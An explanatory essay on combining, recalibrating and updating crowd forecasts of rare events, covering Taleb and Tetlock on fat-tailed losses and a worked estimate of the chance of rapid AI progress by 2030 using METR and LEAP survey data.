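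*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random errors push an average towards 50%. This raises the average forecast of a rare event, which is also a reason to adjust it downwards. The median avoids this problem. When a pooled forecast is above the base rate, there is reason to lower it if the forecasters were careless and to raise it if they had separate evidence.

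Extremizing also makes the forecast worse if the forecasters share a mistaken starting point, as Peker and Wilkening (2022) warn in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*. If the adjusted forecast is above every individual one and nobody can name the separate pieces of evidence that justify it, the adjustment is too large.

### Step 3: recalibrate only if the past record fits

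For political contracts on Kalshi a month or more before closing, Le estimated a recalibration slope of 1.73. If the intercept is zero, multiplying the logit of a 10-cent price (−2.20) by this slope gives −3.80, which lowers the forecast from 10% to about 2%.

The 2% estimate is sensitive to the slope and intercept used. For contracts on the Trump administration alone, the slope ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left. Those slopes would adjust a 10% forecast to 23% and 2.7%, respectively. An intercept of 0.7 would raise the 2.2% to 4.3%. About 40% of Kalshi's political contracts paid out, so they may be a poor guide to rare events such as coups.

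Recalibrating a forecast that was already good can make it worse. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, tried six recalibration methods on pooled forecasts of nine exchange rates, most of them already close to calibrated. Every statistically significant change in the logarithmic score was for the worse. Their pooled forecasts of US inflation were clearly miscalibrated, and a correction with two fitted numbers improved the score slightly while one with 13 made it worse, though neither difference was significant.

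Extremizing and recalibration correct some of the same error. A recalibration slope fitted to a crowd's past pooled forecasts already adjusts for those forecasts being too close to 50%, so extremizing as well corrects for this twice.

If two sources have long records, it is worth checking how often events followed each combination of their forecasts. In an example from *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), one expert forecasts a 1/3 chance of an event for the first two thirds of the days and 2/3 after that, while the other forecasts 2/3 for the first third of the days and 1/3 after that. If both are calibrated, the event must happen on two thirds of the days when they disagree and never when they both say 1/3. Any ordinary average would give 1/3 on the days when they agree.

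### Step 4: turn different deadlines into yearly rates

Forecasts of rare events often can't be checked against outcomes, but they can be checked against each other. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call consistency a "silver standard" for such cases. A probability p over T years implies a constant yearly rate of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). With several deadlines, we can work out the rate for each stretch of time. Suppose a crowd gives a coup a 3% chance within three months, 5% within a year and 20% within five years:

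| Period | Chance it happens then, if it hasn't already | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | 3% | 11.5% |
| Months 4–12 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Years 2–5 | 15.8% | 4.2% |

These forecasts imply that the next three months are about four times as dangerous as the rest of the year. That makes sense if there is a disputed election next month. Otherwise the 3% is probably too high, since forecasters on Metaculus tend to overestimate events that could happen on any day. If the later deadline has the lower probability, at least one forecast must be wrong, perhaps because people last updated the two questions at different times.

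### Step 5: compare the forecast with a base rate

Comparing a forecast with the base rate is easiest in odds. If coups in similar countries happen in 2% of years and the crowd says 5%, the crowd has multiplied the odds by 2.6. Someone checking the forecast should be able to name evidence that is at least 2.6 times as common before coups as in other years. If they can't, the forecast should move back towards 2%. A forecast of 0.5% would divide the odds by four, and would need similarly strong evidence that this country is unusually safe.

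There may be no obvious group of similar cases. A commenter on Sevilla's post suggests using the crowd's closing forecast from an earlier version of the same question. This step has gone wrong if two reasonable base rates differ tenfold and the conclusion depends on which one we choose. It has also gone wrong if, without any new reason, we move the forecast back towards the base rate after moving it away in step 2.

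### Step 6: refresh the forecast when signs appear

A median of all forecasts responds slowly to news because most of them are old. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, look for a shift in the forecasts. They sort forecasts into five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and calculate how likely it is that each past moment was a turning point, with forecasts following different patterns across the bands before and after it. They then take a weighted median, where each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the latest turning point.

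Suppose eight people forecast 2% and then four people forecast 25%. The ordinary median is 2%. With the paper's settings, the four new forecasts get most of the weight and the result is 25%. But if the four new forecasts are 15%, the result stays at 2%, because 2% and 15% are in the same band. Narrower bands for low probabilities, with edges at perhaps 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, would probably work better for a rare event.

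On 650 Metaculus questions, the method's average Brier score was 0.137, compared with 0.143 for the ordinary median. Using only the latest 20% of forecasts also scored 0.143, and steadily discounting older forecasts scored 0.151. The improvement is small, and the method can't correct a crowd that moves the wrong way. Hassoun and colleagues show four questions on which the crowd moved the wrong way.

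If nobody has forecast since the news broke, we have to update the forecast by hand. If the last forecast gave a government a 3% chance of falling, and the news is ten times as likely when a government is about to fall as when it isn't, the odds rise from 3:97 to 30:97, a probability of about 24%.

### When to act

A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

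Suppose a company can move its staff and stock out of a country for $200,000, which would save it $10 million if there were a coup. Moving is worthwhile if the chance of a coup is above 2%. If nine forecasters say 1% and one says 30%, the company should stay if it uses the median of 1%, which gives an expected saving of $100,000, but leave if it uses the mean of 3.9%, which gives $390,000.

The company should leave if there is more than a 1 in 29 chance that the dissenter knows something the others don't, because the best forecast is then above 2%. It can make this decision without knowing which average is better in general. A phone call might reveal whether the dissenter knows something the others don't.

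The calculation should include only the loss that leaving would prevent. If that were just $5 million, the threshold would be 4%, and the company should stay even if it trusts the mean.

### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme losses

The company's calculation assumed that every coup causes the same loss. Nassim Taleb's main objection to forecasting tournaments is that real losses vary enormously, so a forecaster can be accurate about whether a disaster will happen and still badly underestimate the expected harm. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) called the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

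Taleb and colleagues give the formula in their 2023 reply to Tetlock. If P(x) is the chance that a loss exceeds x, the expected loss from disasters larger than K is

K × P(K) + the sum (integral) of P(x) over all x above K

If losses follow a bell curve, the second term is negligible for high thresholds. If they are fat-tailed, meaning that P(x) falls only as fast as x^(−α), the total is α ÷ (α − 1) times the first term (Taleb, 2019, *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*). That is 1.5 times for α = 3 and 7.7 times for α = 1.15. When α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) estimated in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that α is below 1 for pandemic deaths, based on 2,500 years of pandemics.

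Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but the correction is still large. With α = 0.8, a threshold of one million deaths and a limit of eight billion, the expected toll is about 26 times the product of the threshold and the probability of reaching it.

This doesn't rule out yes-or-no questions, because we can ask about several thresholds. Here are some invented forecasts for a pandemic:

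| Deaths exceed | Chance | Adds at least this much to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 2% | 180,000 |
| 100 million | 0.4% | 360,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.08% | 720,000 |

The first question alone suggests 100,000 expected deaths, while all four together imply between 1.36 million and about 12 million. Taleb notes that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take infinitely many bets, but four questions are enough to show that the first is misleading.

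However, more than half of the minimum comes from the 0.08% forecast, and it would take over 10,000 independent questions to check whether such forecasts should be twice as high. A good record on questions with chances of 10% to 90% is very weak evidence that the 0.08% is accurate. Tetlock and colleagues largely accept this. They expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and say the methods were meant only for short-range questions.

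Tetlock and his coauthors reply that anyone who sounds an alarm is relying on a probability, even an unstated one. If probabilities were ignored, a vivid worst-case story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo limit their call for precaution to risks that multiply and threaten whole systems, such as contagion, and admit that some risk claims are "frivolous". Tetlock seems right, because it is hard to call a claim frivolous without judging how likely it is.

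Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it makes to revise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. By the rule for acting, Taleb's revision changes the decision only if the precaution costs between 15% and 17% of the avoidable loss, while Tetlock's changes it for any cost between 1% and 10%, which probably covers many more precautions. Sudden events tend to resemble Tetlock's example, since small probabilities can easily change tenfold.

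The two approaches can be combined to estimate the expected loss. Historical data can give the shape of the tail, α, but not whether this year is unusually dangerous. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo warn that more global travel makes the historical gaps between pandemics a poor guide to current risk. A crowd can supply an up-to-date P(K), and if α is above 1, multiplying K × P(K) by α ÷ (α − 1) gives the expected loss. Tetlock says that his 2013 paper with Taleb, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, recognised the two approaches as complementary, but Taleb says that it claimed the exact opposite for fat-tailed losses.

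### What it costs to raise every small probability

Raising all of a crowd's low forecasts because it might underestimate disasters can lose money. Suppose the company faces 1,000 decisions like the one above, and the crowd correctly gives each coup a 1% chance. Tripling every forecast puts them all above the 2% threshold, so the company spends $200 million on 1,000 withdrawals, 990 of which are false alarms, to avoid $100 million in losses. If the true chance were 3%, the same $200 million would avoid $300 million in losses. Tripling is therefore a good idea only if the true chance is above 2%, and the evidence from markets and Metaculus suggests that low forecasts are more often too high than too low.

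Lowering the bar for an alarm also gets more expensive the further one goes. Tetlock and colleagues give approximate rates of hits and false alarms for superforecasters at three levels of caution. If these rates held for 1,000 cases with a 2% base rate, which is optimistic, the results would be:

| Share of events caught | Events caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Extra false alarms per extra event caught |
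|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 157 | – |
| 84% | 17 | 490 | 49 |
| 99% | 20 | 882 | 131 |

Going from 50% to 84% makes sense only if catching one more event is worth at least 49 false alarms. That could easily be true of a pandemic that early action would stop. The company in the example would only break even, because the 49 false alarms and one useful withdrawal would cost $10 million in total, and the useful withdrawal would save the same amount.

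## Applying the method to an abrupt advance in AI

Scoring a forecast of an "abrupt advance" requires a numerical definition. A workable one is five years of progress at the earlier rate, on a stated measure, within one year. Under the AI Impacts formula, this is a four-year discontinuity, because the formula subtracts the year that passed.

The definition also has to specify the earlier rate of progress. METR's measure of the longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time stood at 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it doubles every seven months, five years of progress means 8.6 doublings, which would take it to almost 1,200 hours. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo now puts the doubling time at four months. At that rate, five years of progress means 15 doublings, to about 50 years of full-time work, which is far less likely.

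METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on the current pace of AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of a combined index of benchmarks. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about two years of progress at the earlier pace, which is a discontinuity of about one year. When models from all developers are included, scores have grown 1.4 times as fast. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current speed-up, but outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

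Going from two years of AI progress in one year to five would be a big step. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. To double the overall pace, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is consistent with software supplying between half and two thirds of normal progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model their work must speed up by the square of the software speedup. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a fivefold pace would need software to improve 7 to 9 times as fast and researchers to work about 50 to 80 times as fast, unless spending on computing also accelerated.

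### What the forecasts are

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039 and a 50% chance that it will be by 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

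Because these dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, we need to multiply their probabilities by 80%. (Multiplying medians is only approximately right.)

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall | Yearly rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, so quoting "2050" as the panel's median makes its forecast sound about seven years earlier than it was.

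For a shorter-range forecast, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and asked economists, superforecasters and members of the public how likely each description was to fit best. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The middle half of the economists' estimates ranged from 7% to 20%.

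That survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The paper's appendix compares it with a LEAP survey from February and March 2026. The median was 10% for both experts and superforecasters in the economists' survey, and 20% for experts and 15% for superforecasters in the LEAP survey. The later survey had different participants, so the increase may not mean that forecasters changed their minds.

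An earlier LEAP figure, 23% in 2025, is harder to interpret. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) noted that the question asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario. If everyone were certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the chance of "rapid" being the most popular choice would be zero. The institute then corrected its wording, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

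The panel's long-run views have moved slowly. It forecast AI's importance by 2040 in mid-2025 and again nine months later, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Panelists also disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that this disagreement accounts for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

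A smaller group has revised its forecasts much faster. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI will write code so well that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change. After METR's assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect AI researchers better than any human team to arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

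The group infers from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even its most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Suppose METR's figures would show such a speed-up in 80% of cases where it was real and in 10% of cases where it wasn't. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then think the speed-up only 25% likely to be real. The group has mostly concluded that its model was wrong, which is reasonable given how often forecasts of AI have been too low. But its simple extrapolations, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, rely on much of the same recent data, so their agreement is weaker evidence for those dates than it seems.

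### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

In late 2021 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued publicly about whether AI advances in jumps. Christiano expected weaker systems to transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrived, causing several years of visibly faster growth. He thought jumps happen mainly in areas where few people have been working. In his view, Go programs could improve suddenly because hardly anyone had invested in them, but a single discovery adds less in a field that already receives billions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought crucial abilities could appear with little economic effect beforehand, and that the past trend did not rule out a sudden breakthrough in proving theorems.

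Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, driven by automation. But Yudkowsky expected the world to end first, so any win would come too late for him to collect. They eventually compared forecasts on whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano first gave less than 4%, then raised this to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

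In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal result (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). It solved five of the six problems but not the last, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. Yudkowsky's forecast of a gold was therefore better, but Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem.

The gold was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on such questions. Had there been no gold, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1, because Christiano had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%. A commenter thought that doubling was far too much, since neither man had studied the question carefully, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update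 very little.

The result is even weaker evidence about jumps. An AI had reached the silver standard in 2024, so gold could have been the next step on a steep trend. Christiano had said that a bronze or silver wouldn't surprise him, and that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The gold was therefore evidence that AI was progressing faster than he had thought. To test the argument about jumps, both men would have needed to forecast the largest gain in any single year.

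### A worked case: rapid progress by 2030

There is no published crowd forecast for five years of AI progress in one year. The closest question is whether experts will judge at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. Fast but steady progress could also lead there, so this is a forecast of a very large advance, abrupt or not. These are the six steps, with an assumption for each:

| Step | Assumption | Forecast |
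|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual forecasts | Start from the median LEAP expert in early 2026 | 20% |
| 2. Separate evidence | Panelists mostly share public evidence, so don't extremize | 20% |
| 3. Past record | Double the odds, because AI forecasts have been too low | 33% |
| 4. Other deadlines | Give the panel's AGI dates equal weight | 22% |
| 5. Base rate | No suitable one exists, so change nothing | 22% |
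| 6. News | Double the odds for METR's findings | 36% |

Starting from the experts' forecasts makes sense because, according to Todd, superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than experts have. The doubling in step 3 is a judgement. Past misses show that the correction should probably be upward, but they have too few separate causes to establish its size. They also mostly concern benchmarks, while the rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory.

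Step 4 shows that the panel's forecasts conflict. At 1.6% a year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 7%. The rapid scenario looks harder to reach than AGI, since it includes physical work and allows no extra cost, yet the experts gave it 20%. Panelists may have been willing to choose "rapid" for a world that fell short of that description but was closer to it than to "moderate", or some may not have compared their two answers. Doubling the odds of the 7% as well gives 14%, and averaging the log odds of 14% and 33% gives 22%.

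To see which assumption matters most, we can change one at a time and keep the others fixed:

| Assumption | Range tried | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 10% to 30%, the experts' middle half | 27% to 42% |
| Correction for the past record | None to tripled odds | 22% to 46% |
| Weight on the AGI dates | All to none | 24% to 50% |
| News since the survey | No change to five times the odds | 22% to 58% |

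The forecast depends most on how one interprets the news. If the faster pace came mainly from something temporary, or from tuning models to benchmarks, the news should hardly change the forecast. If AI is causing most of the speed-up and each improvement speeds up the next, multiplying the odds by five may be about right. METR's redacted evidence is directly relevant to this question, so people who have seen it could reasonably give a probability much higher or lower than 36%. The corrections in steps 3 and 6 overlap. Earlier forecasts were too low partly because progress sped up, and METR measured more of the same speed-up, so using the largest value for both corrections would count some evidence twice.

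The adjustment hardly matters for some decisions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. If we treat moderate progress like slow progress, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 36% raises the risk of catastrophe from 1.8% to 2.4%. Few precautions are worth taking at 2.4% but not at 1.8%. The adjustment matters more to someone deciding whether to train for a job that AI would take over in the rapid scenario.

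### Where the record stops helping

Step 5 changed nothing because no technology has ever done most of the work of improving itself. The historical rate of large jumps, around 0.1% a year per technology, comes from ships, aircraft and materials that couldn't design their successors. Cotra argues that faster research could make AI better at research, and that this could compound within a year. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and human labour can't grow fast enough to compensate. No past case shows which effect is stronger. Sempere suspects that AI forecasters don't have the correct hypothesis in mind at all, since most observers failed to foresee large language models.

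Many of the questions also resolve too late. If the experts' median is right, the AGI forecast will take more than two decades to score. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that expert accuracy declined towards chance five years ahead, though a later study of slow-moving political variables found good accuracy over 25 years. Predicting little change usually works for variables chosen because they move slowly, so the later study is weak reassurance about long-range AI forecasts. Rewards also stop working, because someone who correctly predicts unimaginable wealth gets a prize that is worth little by then. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to say that it won't happen.

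Forecasts of AI, like warnings of war, may also change what people do. Lifland and colleagues say their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for one. Suppose an advance has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 42%. If the advance doesn't happen, we can't judge the 60% without knowing whether anyone slowed development. A slowdown is plausible. The LEAP panel's median forecast is a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

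### Early signs and what they should do to the forecast

It helps to decide how much a sign would change the forecast before it appears, as Christiano did. Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds. The multipliers below are rough judgements for the worked question about 2030, starting from 36%:

| Sign | Latest reading | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of benchmark progress across all developers | 1.4 times the 2024–25 rate | At least 2 times throughout 2027: odds × 2, to 53% | Back to the old rate: odds ÷ 2, to 22% |
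| Task length at 80% success | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2027: odds × 2, to 53% | Under 8 hours at the end of 2028: odds ÷ 3, to 16% |
| Robots doing varied work in unfamiliar homes | Not part of METR's assessment | Reliable and as cheap as people by 2028: odds × 3, to 63% | Still unreliable in 2029: odds ÷ 3, to 16% |

An eight-hour task length in early 2027 would be weak evidence of an abrupt advance, because doubling every seven months from 3.1 hours reaches eight hours by about February. A result is informative only if it differs from the trend. Reaching 100 hours by the end of 2027, for example, would take five doublings in about 20 months, or one every four months.

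Changes in how much AI speeds up researchers may appear before changes in benchmark scores. Lifland and colleagues track this for coding by subtracting 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means no help, and measuring how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers go from working twice as fast with AI as without it to three times as fast in six months, the remainder has doubled from 1 to 2, and another six months at that rate would make them five times as fast. The main weakness is that the data are often self-reports, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's staff, for example, informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's calculation.

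News that repeats a known sign should barely change a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the company has said it may soon reach that threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. Anyone who has doubled the odds because of that report shouldn't double them again when Anthropic makes a formal announcement. The signs in the table also overlap, since faster progress on benchmarks usually comes with AI completing longer tasks. If several signs appear together, the strongest should get its full multiplier and the others only a little extra.

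Economic growth is a poor early sign, even though Christiano's side of the argument relies on it. Karger and colleagues' pooled forecasts from economists put the 10th and 90th percentiles for average growth in 2025–2029 at 0.7% and 4.6% overall, and at 1.2% and 6.4% in the rapid scenario. If both forecasts follow bell curves, growth of 2.5% would be about 0.6 times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the overall forecast, so it would lower the 36% probability of that scenario only to about 25%. The full five-year figure also won't be available until 2030, when almost nothing will be left to forecast.
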